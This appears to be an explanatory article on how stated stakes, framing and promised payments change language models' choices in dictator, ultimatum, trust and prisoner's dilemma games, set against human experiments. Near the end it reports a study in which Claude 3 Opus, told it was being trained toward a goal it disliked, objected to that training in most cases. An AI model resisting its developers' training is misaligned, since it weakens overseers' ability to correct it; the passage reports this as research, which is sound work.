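# How stake size and framing change language models' choices in economic games

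## The four games and how a language model plays them

Economic games are small decision problems with exact rules and payoffs. Experimental economists use them to measure people's generosity, trust and cooperation by giving participants money, explaining what each choice would bring, and recording what they do. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers have given the same games to large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People now use these models as agents to negotiate and make decisions for them. The result is usually a single figure, for example that a model gives away half its money or cooperates in 70 percent of its decisions.

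Such a figure is of limited use if it holds only for the exact prompt that produced it. The two differences between prompts that matter here are the stated stake and the frame. The stated stake is the amount of money, points or penalty that the prompt says depends on the choice, whether or not anyone pays it. The frame is the wording around a game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged.

### Dividing money: dictator, ultimatum and trust

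In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives an endowment (the sum a player has to divide, send or keep) and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator would give nothing, but people often give something. Because the second player cannot respond, the gift cannot be a tactic, so economists interpret it as a sign of altruism or a preference for equal shares.

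The ultimatum game adds a reply. A proposer offers the responder an amount *s* out of $100. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 100 − *s* and the responder gets *s*; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the offer is $20. The responder now chooses between $20 and $0, and a purely self-interested responder takes the $20. The same goes for an offer of $1. A self-interested proposer who foresees this offers $1, or whatever the smallest possible amount is. (Even $0 might pass, since a responder with an offer of nothing loses nothing by accepting.)

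*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) calls accepting any offer rational in the sense of subgame perfection, which means that a player's plan has to make sense at every point the game could reach, including just after a miserly offer. Nash equilibrium, a weaker and better-known standard, allows other outcomes. It requires only that no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. If the responder plans to refuse anything below $50 and the proposer offers $50, neither gains by changing alone, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because a self-interested responder who actually faced an offer of $20 would accept it. A proposer may therefore offer $50 out of generosity, or may just expect a low offer to be refused. The second motive can't explain a dictator's gift of $50, because the recipient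 has no power to refuse.

In the trust game, an investor with $100 sends some amount *x* to a banker. The amount triples, and the banker then returns any part *y* of the 3*x*. The investor ends with 100 − *x* + *y* and the banker with 3*x* − *y*. For example, if the investor sends $50, the banker receives $150; if the banker returns $75, the investor finishes with $125 and the banker with $75. The banker moves last and gains nothing by returning money, so a self-interested banker returns $0. A self-interested investor who expects this sends $0, and the two finish with $100 and $0. If the investor instead sent all $100 and the banker returned half of the $300, each would finish with $150. The amount sent depends partly on what the investor expects the banker to return, so an investor may send little because of pessimism about the banker rather than greed.

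### The prisoner's dilemma

Here both players choose at the same time, and each can either cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation; the cooperator in that case gets S, the "sucker's" payoff. Two cooperators get R each, the reward, and two defectors get P each, the punishment. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the common textbook values 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, the row player's payoff standing first:

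| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting pays more whatever the column player does, so economists say that defection dominates. The game is symmetric, so two purely self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This reasoning holds whenever T > R and P > S, regardless of the size of the gaps.

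Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by switching alone. If both cooperate (3, 3), either player can gain by defecting. If only one cooperates (5, 0), that player can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting. If both defect (1, 1), a player who switches alone drops to 0. Studies of repeated play usually also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate.

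Not all papers use the payoffs in the table above. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents the game as a criminal interrogation and states the outcomes as penalties: 0 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for a lone cooperator. Lower numbers are better here, so defection still dominates (0 beats 2, and 6 beats 10). The steps from best outcome to worst are 2, 4 and 4, compared with 2, 2 and 1 in the table, so this is not quite the textbook game in different units.

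The action labels, the names that a prompt gives to the choices, also vary. Han and colleagues call the cooperative action "Option B", while *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) calls it "Option A". Anyone comparing the two has to check first which letter means cooperation.

### Getting a choice out of a model

A model plays a game by continuing a text. The researcher sends it a prompt, which usually consists of a system message that sets the general scene and a user message that contains the rules and the question. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), the default system message is "You are a helpful assistant." In the user message for the dictator game, the model is told that it must divide $100 with another player and give one amount in square brackets. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language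 Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) opens its prompt with a greeting and an invitation to play, and adds a worked example in which the dictator keeps $60.

Every such prompt includes something beyond the rules of the game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the system message for the ultimatum game assigns a role, "You are a proposer." Jackson and colleagues' banker prompt includes a statement that each player's goal is to earn more, but their investor prompt does not. Some researchers also add a persona instruction, which tells the model what kind of player to be. Han and colleagues gave every player either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", so an overall cooperation figure from their experiment is an average over both instructions and doesn't directly measure how a model plays with neither.

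Models' choices depend on the answer format and on whether they can reason before answering. Wang and colleagues tested four models in five game roles, first letting them name any amount and then offering a menu of 21 options. The menu significantly changed the answers in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, drew the payoffs of two-by-two games at random and checked how often a model's action belonged to at least one Nash equilibrium. The share ranged from 64 to 85 percent across models when they had to answer at once, and from 73 to 94 percent when they reasoned in writing first. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, reached 99.5 percent. The lowest share, 64 percent, is close to the roughly 62.5 percent that a coin toss would score, since both actions belong to some equilibrium in a quarter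 of such games and only one does in the rest.

Researchers then have to turn the reply into a number. Jackson and colleagues used a simple pattern-matching rule to find the bracketed amount. For the 4.3 percent of replies where the rule failed, two other language models read the text, and a person settled any disagreement. Researchers also have to decide how to handle replies with no usable answer. Wang and colleagues discard them and keep asking until they have 100 valid ones, and they recommend reporting the number discarded. Han and colleagues ask again up to twice and then record a defection, which can only lower their cooperation figures.

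The same prompt can produce different replies, because a model normally draws its words at random. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

τ is the temperature. Suppose the only possible answers are "50" and "40", and "50" scores higher by 1. The model answers 50 about 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, and this share approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches 0. Of twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, five set the temperature at 1 and three at 0. Han and colleagues used 1, as did Dong and colleagues.

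Researchers therefore ask the model many times and summarise its replies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the summary is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which the model cooperates. In the other three games, it is usually a mean amount, best expressed as a share of the endowment. If four replies to a $100 dictator prompt give $50, $50, $40 and $0, the mean share given is 35 percent. Shares can be compared across endowments, since $50 out of $100 and $500 out of $1,000 are both one half.

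A summary rate is more reliable when it is based on more draws. With 100 independent decisions, a measured rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and with ten decisions the margin is about 30 points. Some experiments use small samples. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one run using the most probable answer and three to five random runs per model and condition. That is enough to detect a change from nearly always making a choice to nearly never making it, but not changes much smaller than that.

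More runs do not always produce more varied answers, either. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave exactly $50 in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' dictator runs. As ultimatum responder, it was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs. It therefore matched the self-interested prediction as responder but missed it by $50 as dictator. The identical replies show that one model has a near-certain answer to a prompt, so they are not comparable to 100 people agreeing.

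### One round or many, and against whom

In one-shot play, the model decides once. In repeated play, the same two players meet for several rounds, and the researcher adds the record of earlier moves to each new prompt. With no fixed last round, even a selfish player can have reason to cooperate, because the other player may respond to a defection in later rounds. A known last round removes that reason, at least in theory. In round ten of ten, both players defect because no round follows. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. Han and colleagues announce the ten-round limit, so the prediction for self-interested players in their game is still defection in every round.

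Findings from one-shot and repeated games are not directly comparable. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) discuss Brookins and DeBacker's finding that GPT-3.5 leans towards fairness and cooperation alongside Akata and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 is rigid and less tolerant. These findings do not contradict each other, because the first comes from one-shot play and the second from repeated play by a different model.

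The other player also matters. In a one-shot dictator game, the prompt mentions another player, but usually nobody fills that role, and the game ends once the model gives its number. In self-play, two copies of the same model play each other, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, which never paired different models. Any change to the prompt reaches both players, and each reacts to the other's changed behavior, so a small initial effect can grow over the rounds. For the same reason, one player's ten decisions are not independent, and Han and colleagues compute their margins of error from whole pairs of players. Averages can also mislead. Of 24,000 ten-round records from six models, 11.1 percent contained no cooperation and 28.5 percent contained only cooperation.

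Instead of using self-play, researchers can test a model against an opponent whose behaviour they control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Fontana and colleagues, who ran 100-round games against opponents that defected at various set rates. Meta's Llama 3 exploited every opponent except one that always cooperated. Self-play would have shown this less clearly, because the opponent's behaviour changes along with the model's.

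### One prompt in four versions

Here is a dictator prompt like those above, followed by three variations. The story's setting comes from Dong and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to rewrite each of their games in dozens of ways. Their settings include a surprise bonus at work and money left over from a project.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | You have $100. Decide how much to give to another player, who has to take what you give. You keep the rest. Answer with one whole number. |
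| Larger sum | You have $100,000. Decide how much to give to another player, who has to take what you give. You keep the rest. Answer with one whole number. |
| Role label | You are a king. You have $100. Decide how much to give to another player, who has to take what you give. You keep the rest. Answer with one whole number. |
| Story | Your employer surprises you with a $100 bonus. Decide how much to pass on to a stranger, who has to take what you give. You keep the rest. Answer with one whole number. |

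The second version changes the stated stake. The third adds a role label (a name or description for a player), and the fourth adds a story frame (a narrative setting for the same choices and outcomes). A purely self-interested player gives nothing in all four versions, and one who always splits evenly gives half in all four. But someone who gives $30 out of $100 might reasonably give a larger or smaller share of $100,000, and the word "king" suggests wealth that isn't in the rules. Researchers typically have only a mean share from the first version. Even if a model gives $50 in all 100 runs of that version, this may not predict what it will give in the other three.

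## How people respond to larger sums and different wording

Economists have been testing how people play these games with larger stakes and different wording since about 1990. If people cared only about their own money and made no mistakes, neither change would alter their choices. So if their choices do change, something else must be affecting them, such as a taste for fairness, a fear of losing the money, or a guess about the other player.

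### Larger sums to divide

Dictators give away 28.3 percent of their endowment on average, according to Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, which pools the results of earlier experiments. About 36 percent give nothing, so the rest must give about 44 percent on average. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked the analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one exception: people give less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient. (That is a change in the rules, so it isn't a frame.)

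To find out whether the share depends on the sum, Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants. They included only experiments with real money. Their measure is Cohen's *d*, which here is

*d* = (mean share offered at low stakes − mean share offered at high stakes) / standard deviation of the shares

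A positive *d* means people offer a smaller share when more is at stake. For dictators, *d* was 0.145, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.27. For ultimatum proposers, it was 0.017, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14. If the shares in a typical experiment have a standard deviation of 25 points, the dictator result means a drop of less than 4 points, for example from 30 percent to just over 26. The difference between the two games was not statistically significant, so stakes may matter equally little in both.

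Most of these experiments didn't raise the stakes by much. The median high stake in the dictator game was $20, and the median increase was 4.5-fold. Larney and colleagues therefore also fitted a line relating the dictator effect to the size of the increase:

*d* = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake / low stake)

The line gives about 0.2 for a tenfold increase and 0.44 for a hundredfold one. But only three of the 18 dictator comparisons went beyond tenfold, and two of those come from a single experiment in Bangladesh with 45 people in each version. In that experiment, *d* was 1.10 when dictators gave from their own stake and −0.10 when they took from the recipient's. The line is therefore not a reliable guide for very large sums.

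A larger stake gives ultimatum proposers a reason to offer a smaller share, because generosity costs them more, and a reason to offer a larger one, because a refusal also costs them more. Someone who offers 40 percent of $100,000 gives up $40,000, but would lose the other $60,000 if the responder refused. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2017), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, think these opposing incentives are one reason why published results conflict. When Munier and Zaharia raised the stake fiftyfold in France and Romania, proposers moved towards an even split, although responders were willing to accept less than before.

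Karagözoğlu and Urhan also blame small samples, differences in how (or whether) experimenters paid people, and a failure to control for income and attitudes to risk. Carpenter and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem with small samples. Proposers offered 45 percent of $10 and 41 percent of $100, and the researchers concluded that stakes made no difference, but with only 39 games they were unlikely to detect a difference that small.

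Responders seem to react more strongly than proposers to larger stakes. They are hard to study because proposers rarely make offers low enough that people might refuse them. To get more low offers, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, explained to proposers in eight Indian villages why a very low offer made sense, and 88 percent of offers were below 30 percent of the stake. The stakes ranged from 20 rupees (1.6 hours' pay) to 20,000 rupees (1,600 hours' pay), so refusing a fifth of the stake cost a responder from about 20 minutes' pay to 320 hours' pay.

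In the villagers' main treatment, rejections fell from 46 percent at 20 rupees to 36 percent at 200, 20 percent at 2,000 and zero at 20,000. The figure for 20,000 rupees is based on few people. Across all treatments, one responder in 24 refused at that stake, according to the blog summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). Slonim and Roth had found a smaller decline in Slovakia, where players went through ten rounds with changing partners. Responders rejected 17 percent of offers at the lowest stake and 9 percent at a stake 25 times larger. Offers at the high stake also gradually fell over the rounds, presumably as proposers learned that responders would accept less.

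In all these experiments, people could take real money home. Language models usually play for hypothetical amounts, so the closest human parallel is a questionnaire. In *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, Novakova and Flegr (2013) asked 524 Czech biology students what they would do with hypothetical sums from 20 to 200,000 crowns (about $1 to $10,000). The table shows the students' mean answers as a percentage of the stake.

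| Stated stake | Dictator's gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest offer the responder would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $1 | 28.3 | 45.8 | 41.9 |
| about $10 | 27.9 | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| about $100 | 24.7 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| about $1,000 | 23.6 | 38.7 | 33.4 |
| about $10,000 | 23.3 | 37.2 | 30.1 |

All three figures fall slowly as the stake grows. A ten-thousandfold increase lowers the dictator's gift by 5 points and the lowest acceptable offer by about 12. The stake accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in dictators' gifts, so who was answering mattered far more than how much money the question mentioned. The students filled in the questionnaire straight after an evolutionary biology test, which may have affected their answers to questions about selfishness.

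Larney and colleagues left such questionnaires out because they doubted that people treat one imaginary sum differently from another. The Czech answers suggest that people do, at least a little. It is less clear whether imaginary money also changes how generous people are overall. Forsythe and colleagues found fairer proposals when nobody would be paid, while Cameron, working in Indonesia with stakes of up to about $100, found no significant difference in offers.

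There is less evidence on trust. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues found that investors sent a smaller share when the stake was high, but the share recipients returned didn't change significantly.

### Cooperation for a television jackpot

The British television show *Golden Balls* staged something close to a £100,000 prisoner's dilemma, which no university would let a researcher run. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, a jackpot of £10,000 gives T = 10,000, R = 5,000 and P = S = 0. Economists call this a weak prisoner's dilemma because stealing pays more than splitting against an opponent who splits, but the same against one who steals.

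van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed 574 of these choices. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest £100,150. Contestants chose to split 53 percent of the time. For jackpots up to £500 the figure was 73 percent; it then fell to about 45 percent, and above £1,500 or so the researchers could detect no further decline. So the stake mattered, but mostly at the bottom of the range.

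Although £500 was more than the median British worker earned in a week, it looked trivial next to the other amounts on the show. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". They tested this idea using the largest jackpot still possible, which the host announced before the final draw. In the early episodes, contestants cooperated more when that maximum had been higher, even with the same actual jackpot. The researchers estimate that doubling the maximum raised cooperation by about 12 points. The effect disappeared in the second half of the run, when contestants had had more chance to watch the show and learn what a normal jackpot was.

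Contestants also talked before choosing, often promised to split, and knew they would be on television. Someone might split a small jackpot to look nice because doing so costs them little. Other shows don't follow the same pattern. Studies of the American *Friend or Foe* found that the stake made practically no difference, and on a Dutch show cooperation rose with the stake.

### Changing only the name of the game

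The best-known framing experiment on people is by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004). They had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, telling some that it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game". Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024) recounts that players of the Community Game cooperated far more. The name affected players' choices much more than people who tried to predict those choices had expected, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

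A game's name could affect cooperation in two ways. It might change preferences, so that "Community" makes people care more about the other player or feel worse about cheating. Or it might change beliefs, so that players want the same things as before but expect the other person to cooperate. Both produce the same result in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each player has to guess what the other will do.

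Take the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that a player dislikes betraying a cooperator as much as losing 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, defecting still wins, 1 to 0. This player wants to do whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, then

value of cooperating = 3*p*

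value of defecting = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

and cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. A name that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore turns a defector into a cooperator without touching the player's preferences. A name could also work on the preferences directly. If "Wall Street" cut the dislike of betrayal from 3 points to 1, defecting against a cooperator would be worth 4, and this player would defect at any *p*.

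Researchers can tell these explanations apart by having one player move first and showing that move to the other, who then doesn't have to guess it. If the second player sees the first cooperate and still responds differently under the game's two names, the name must have changed what the second player wants. If the response is the same under both names, but the names matter when the players move at the same time, beliefs are the more likely explanation. The first mover still has to predict the reply, but a first mover who knows the second player will copy the move gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the game is called.

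Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) ran this test with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". People cooperated more under the first name when both moved at once. The difference vanished when they moved in turn. It also vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own action, because the other player then had no free choice for the name to influence. They concluded that names work through beliefs about what the other player will do, and so help players coordinate. Two players who want to match each other can settle on either cooperation or defection, and the name helps them choose the same one. Preferences may still have changed slightly, since an experiment can miss a small effect.

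The dictator game allows another check, because the dictator doesn't have to predict another player's move. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues used it this way in *Do People Care about Social Context?* (2011). *Who cooperates in repeated games*, citing the version published in 2013, notes that framing influenced dictators' giving less than it influences choices in the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect this if names mainly change beliefs about what the other player will do.

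Beliefs about the opponent can matter a great deal in the textbook game but hardly at all in *Golden Balls*, where both choices pay zero if the opponent steals. Only the case where the opponent splits can favour one choice over the other, so a contestant like the player above would make the same choice at any *p* greater than zero. Van den Assem and colleagues found little sign that contestants split more often with opponents who were likely to split, which is consistent with this account.

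A particular name for a game also doesn't always push people in the same direction. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), groups playing a repeated game contributed more when it was called the Wall Street game than when it was called the Community game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of each other. Bernold et al. (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, measured people's social preferences and beliefs separately in a series of public goods games, in which group members decide how much to pay into a common pot. The frames had mixed effects, and both preferences and beliefs helped predict who cooperated.

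### What to expect from a model trained on human text

A first guess is that language models' choices will shift as people's do. In the dictator game, a model should then give away a little under 30 percent of the sum, and a few percentage points less when the sum is thousands of times larger. In the ultimatum game, larger sums should barely change its offers but should lower the smallest share it will accept. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should cooperate less as the stake grows from trivial to serious, then level off. Renaming the game should affect its choices more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the dictator game.

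There is good reason to doubt this guess, because text about a game differs from a record of how people play it. A model's training data may well include the textbook solution, the finding that stakes barely matter, and many retellings of the Wall Street experiment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Game Are You Playing?* uses the experiment to make a point about company culture, and Mitchell Hamline, a law school, named a classroom exercise after it. A model could cooperate more in a "Community Game" because its training data includes reports that people do, even if a new name with the same connotations would not affect its choices.

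The human averages also come from people who differ widely, while one model's answers may all be the same, as GPT-4o's dictator gifts were. If a model gives half every time at both stakes, the standard deviation is zero and Cohen's *d* is undefined. If its answers vary only slightly, a small shift could produce a very large *d*. It is safer to compare models with people in percentage points.

People also judge a sum relative to their pay or to other prizes they could win. For the Indian villagers 20,000 rupees was most of a year's pay, and the *Golden Balls* contestants saw £500 as small because the show had offered the chance to win much more. A prompt that mentions only a $100 stake gives the model no wage or other prizes to compare it with.

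## What a stake is when the player is a language model

When a *Golden Balls* contestant lost a £10,000 jackpot, the amount the host had announced, the amount the producers would have paid and the amount the contestant went home without were the same. With a language model, these amounts can differ, and researchers use "stake" to mean at least four different things.

The most common kind of stake is a number in the prompt, called the stated stake. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a point in the game was worth $50 in one version and $5,000 in the other, and GPT-4o's choices hardly changed. A stake can also be a real payment that someone makes because of the model's choice, or a loss to the person the model acts for. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, had GPT-3.5 advise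 people playing the dictator and ultimatum games, where any money would belong to the person asking. Finally, "high stakes" often means harm described in words, such as a patient who will go untreated if the model chooses badly.

### The same $1,000, imaginary and real

A researcher might ask a model to split an imaginary $1,000 with a stranger, while an agent with access to a client's bank account might have to split a real $1,000.

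| Kind of stake | Imaginary $1,000 | Real $1,000 in a client's account |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment actually made | None | Whatever the model gives away |
| Loss to the person the model acts for | None | Whatever the model gives away |
| Harm described in words | None, unless the researcher adds some | None, unless someone mentions, say, that the rent is due |

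The two cases differ only in the payment and the client's loss, and the model receives neither when it chooses. A model's scores for the next token depend on its weights (the numbers fixed by its training) and the text in its prompt. If the two prompts match word for word, the model gives each answer the same probability in both cases, even though its answer drains half a savings account in one case and has no effect in the other.

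In practice the prompts would differ. The agent's would probably include a balance, the client's instructions and a list of the commands it can use, and any of these could change the split. But a researcher could use exactly the same text with a fake account, and the model couldn't tell that the account was fake. Someone could also connect a real account to a prompt that describes the task as a game. Whether the money is real can affect a choice only through some sign of it in the text.

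A stake can affect a model's later choices if the bank reports a new balance that the model reads before its next decision, or if a developer trains the model on how its payments turned out. A one-shot game involves neither an updated balance nor further training.

The client's loss changes what we should call the choice. A person who gives away half of their own $1,000 is generous, but if an agent gives away half of a client's $1,000 and the client didn't want this, "unauthorised" may be a better word. A high mean gift in a dictator game is therefore not clearly a good result for a payment agent.

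People seem to judge a split differently when a machine makes it for someone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, had 1,153 people in Britain rate eleven ways of dividing £10. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had left it to a language model. They rated the model's offers as less appropriate than the person's, although the most common response stayed the same. In a second experiment, which used the ultimatum game, people considered it more acceptable to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person. The people who receive an agent's offers may therefore be less forgiving than studies of human players suggest.

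### Why experimenters pay people

Economists pay their subjects because they want to control what the subjects are trying to achieve. This idea is called induced value theory, and its standard statement is in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). The theory assumes nonsatiation, which means roughly that if two options differ only in how much money they bring, and choosing costs nothing, a person takes the one that brings more (Smith, 1980, *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*).

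This is a weak assumption, but it does a lot of work. Suppose the experimenter promises a buyer *R*(*q*) dollars for *q* units of some meaningless commodity, which the buyer has to purchase in a laboratory market at price *p*. The buyer's profit is *R*(*q*) − *pq*, and the buyer's satisfaction is *U*[*R*(*q*) − *pq*], where *U* is a function that nobody knows. At the best quantity, the slope is zero:

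*U*′ × [*R*′(*q*) − *p*] = 0

If more money is always better, *U*′ is positive, so the bracket must be zero and *R*′(*q*) = *p*, which doesn't depend on the unknown function *U*. For example, if the experimenter pays $10 for the first unit, $7 for the second and $4 for the third, and the market price is $6, the buyer should stop at two units, whether they love money or only mildly like it. The experimenter's payments determine the demand curve, so the experimenter knows exactly what it is.

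If the buyer is a language model and money makes no difference to it, *U*′ is zero, the equation is true at every quantity, and the theory doesn't predict how many units it will buy. The model may well still buy two, because it can do the arithmetic and its prompt includes an instruction to make a profit. But it would then be following that instruction, and a different one might have led to a different purchase.

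In games about generosity, payment also makes giving costly. A person who gives away $30 out of $100 goes home with $30 less, whereas a model ends up the same whether it answers "30" or "0". Dictators' gifts count as evidence of altruism largely because the giver loses money, so the same number from a model is weaker evidence of altruism.

Wang and colleagues list three conditions that a payment scheme has to meet. Subjects must prefer more pay to less (monotonicity), see how their choices determine their pay (salience), and care about the pay more than about boredom or other distractions (dominance). A prompt can explain how choices determine pay, but it can't by itself give a model a preference for money or make that preference outweigh others.

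Wang and colleagues also suggest that models may not need to be paid, because incentives are meant to stop people from answering untruthfully, and a model that draws its answers from learned probabilities is less likely to do so. This is reasonable for deliberate misreporting. But people also give answers they think the experimenter would like, and Wang and colleagues note that training on human ratings can have a similar effect on a model. If such training has made an even split the most likely answer, it isn't clear what payment would correct that.

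Smith accepted that people may enjoy imaginary profits as a score, which does no harm as long as a higher score is always better. He also thought it could be useful to tell subjects to act as if profits were real, but warned that the results would probably depend more on the experimenter, the subjects and the difficulty of the task than if the profits were real. Most game experiments with language models use imaginary profits.

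### Paying a model in tokens

*Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2022) was an early attempt to pay a model properly. OpenAI charges for its models by the token, and the researchers offered to buy tokens as a reward. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which has long been obsolete, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

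In their trust game, the model was told that the experimenter would buy *X* tokens if it wrote "B" and somewhere between none and 3*X* if it wrote "A". Writing "A" meant trusting a human to be fair. The *X* tokens were worth from $5.30 to $16.20, in steps of ten cents, which gave 110 games (at the prices of the time, $5.30 bought 265,000 tokens). In a second set of games, the payoffs were described as hypothetical. A third and fourth set replaced the human's decision with an unspecified random draw, to check whether the model was just favoring uncertainty or the letter A.

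The model trusted the experimenter in 103 of the 110 games with real tokens and in 26 of the hypothetical ones. It never chose "A" when the tokens were real and the draw was random. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more uniform wording and automated questions, the model trusted the experimenter in 77 games with real tokens and 45 hypothetical ones, which narrowed the gap from 70 percentage points to 29. The amount on offer made no detectable difference in either experiment.

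The model made each choice before receiving anything, and Johnson and Obradovich were still buying the tokens when they wrote the paper. Only the text of the prompts differed when the model chose. One prompt made an offer, and the other stressed that the offer was hypothetical. The answers would have been the same if the researchers had broken every promise, so the result does not support their conclusion that real incentives made the model more trusting. The gap also shrank a lot after they tidied the wording, which suggests that some of it came from the phrasing.

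Another problem with the reward is that buying tokens means paying OpenAI, and the model doesn't obviously benefit when its owner sells more of its services. The model might still act to increase those sales, as a chess program plays to win, but an experiment would have to show that.

In a 2023 companion paper, the two researchers first tested directly for nonsatiation, the preference for a larger payoff over a smaller one. They let several OpenAI models pick their own payoff from a range, with nobody else involved. The most advanced model chose the maximum in 92 percent of trials, and no other model did so more than half the time. It makes sense to run this test before interpreting any gift as a sacrifice, but the result isn't conclusive, since a model that tends to name the largest number in a range would also pass.

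They then had the models play dictator games against three kinds of recipient. The same advanced model was also the most generous, sharing at rates similar to those between people. It gave substantially more to another AI agent than to the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. So even if tokens were worth something to this model, its generosity depended on how the recipient was described. And since each recipient appeared only as a description in the prompt, the model may have been responding to the description.

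### Promises of money to newer models

In work published in January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offered real money to Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic. The prompt said, falsely, that Anthropic was training the model towards a goal it disliked, such as dismissing animal welfare, and let it object. When the prompt added that objections would go to Anthropic's model welfare lead, the model objected in 94 percent of cases in one scenario and 92 percent in the other. Adding a promise of at least $2,000 to spend on the model's interests hardly changed these rates.

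Greenblatt suggests that $2,000 may have been too little, or that Claude doesn't much care about resources. Another possible explanation is that objections were already above 90 percent, leaving little room for an increase.

The welfare lead, Kyle Fish, then kept the promise by asking the model what it wanted and giving $4,000 to charities. Half went to a research centre for AI safety and most of the rest to animal welfare. In one conversation the model replied that it did not "actually have any interests or needs that require a budget". In *Making deals with AIs*, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, spent its share of a bounty on tests of its own biases. But what a model asks for afterwards doesn't show that the prospect of getting it would have changed any earlier choice.

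Promises of money also don't seem to improve models' work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Some prompts offered pay for each correct answer, and some told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither made a detectable difference. Pay couldn't raise scores on addition, where the models scored 100 percent without it, and on the hardest tasks, offering pay doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. In a dictator game, any model can write a larger or smaller number, so the result is only weak evidence about what promised money does there.

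Researchers differ on whether to mention payment to the model. Of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, four describe a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six do not, and two do so only for some tasks. The choice mostly depends on what the study tests. All six that leave payment out set puzzles with a correct answer, such as logic problems, while the four that include it study choices between payoffs. These four include the two that feature the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma.

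Wang and colleagues recommend stating the usual payment rule, mainly to make the results comparable with human ones, but they expect that leaving it out would change little. Their evidence comes from a task in which models divided 100 points between two accounts over 25 rounds and were scored from 0 to 1 on how consistent their choices were. Removing the payment rule lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.004 in one version of the task and had no substantial effect on the other three models. They didn't try this in the dictator or ultimatum game, and the score doesn't measure generosity, since a model could be perfectly consistent by keeping everything in every round or by giving everything away.

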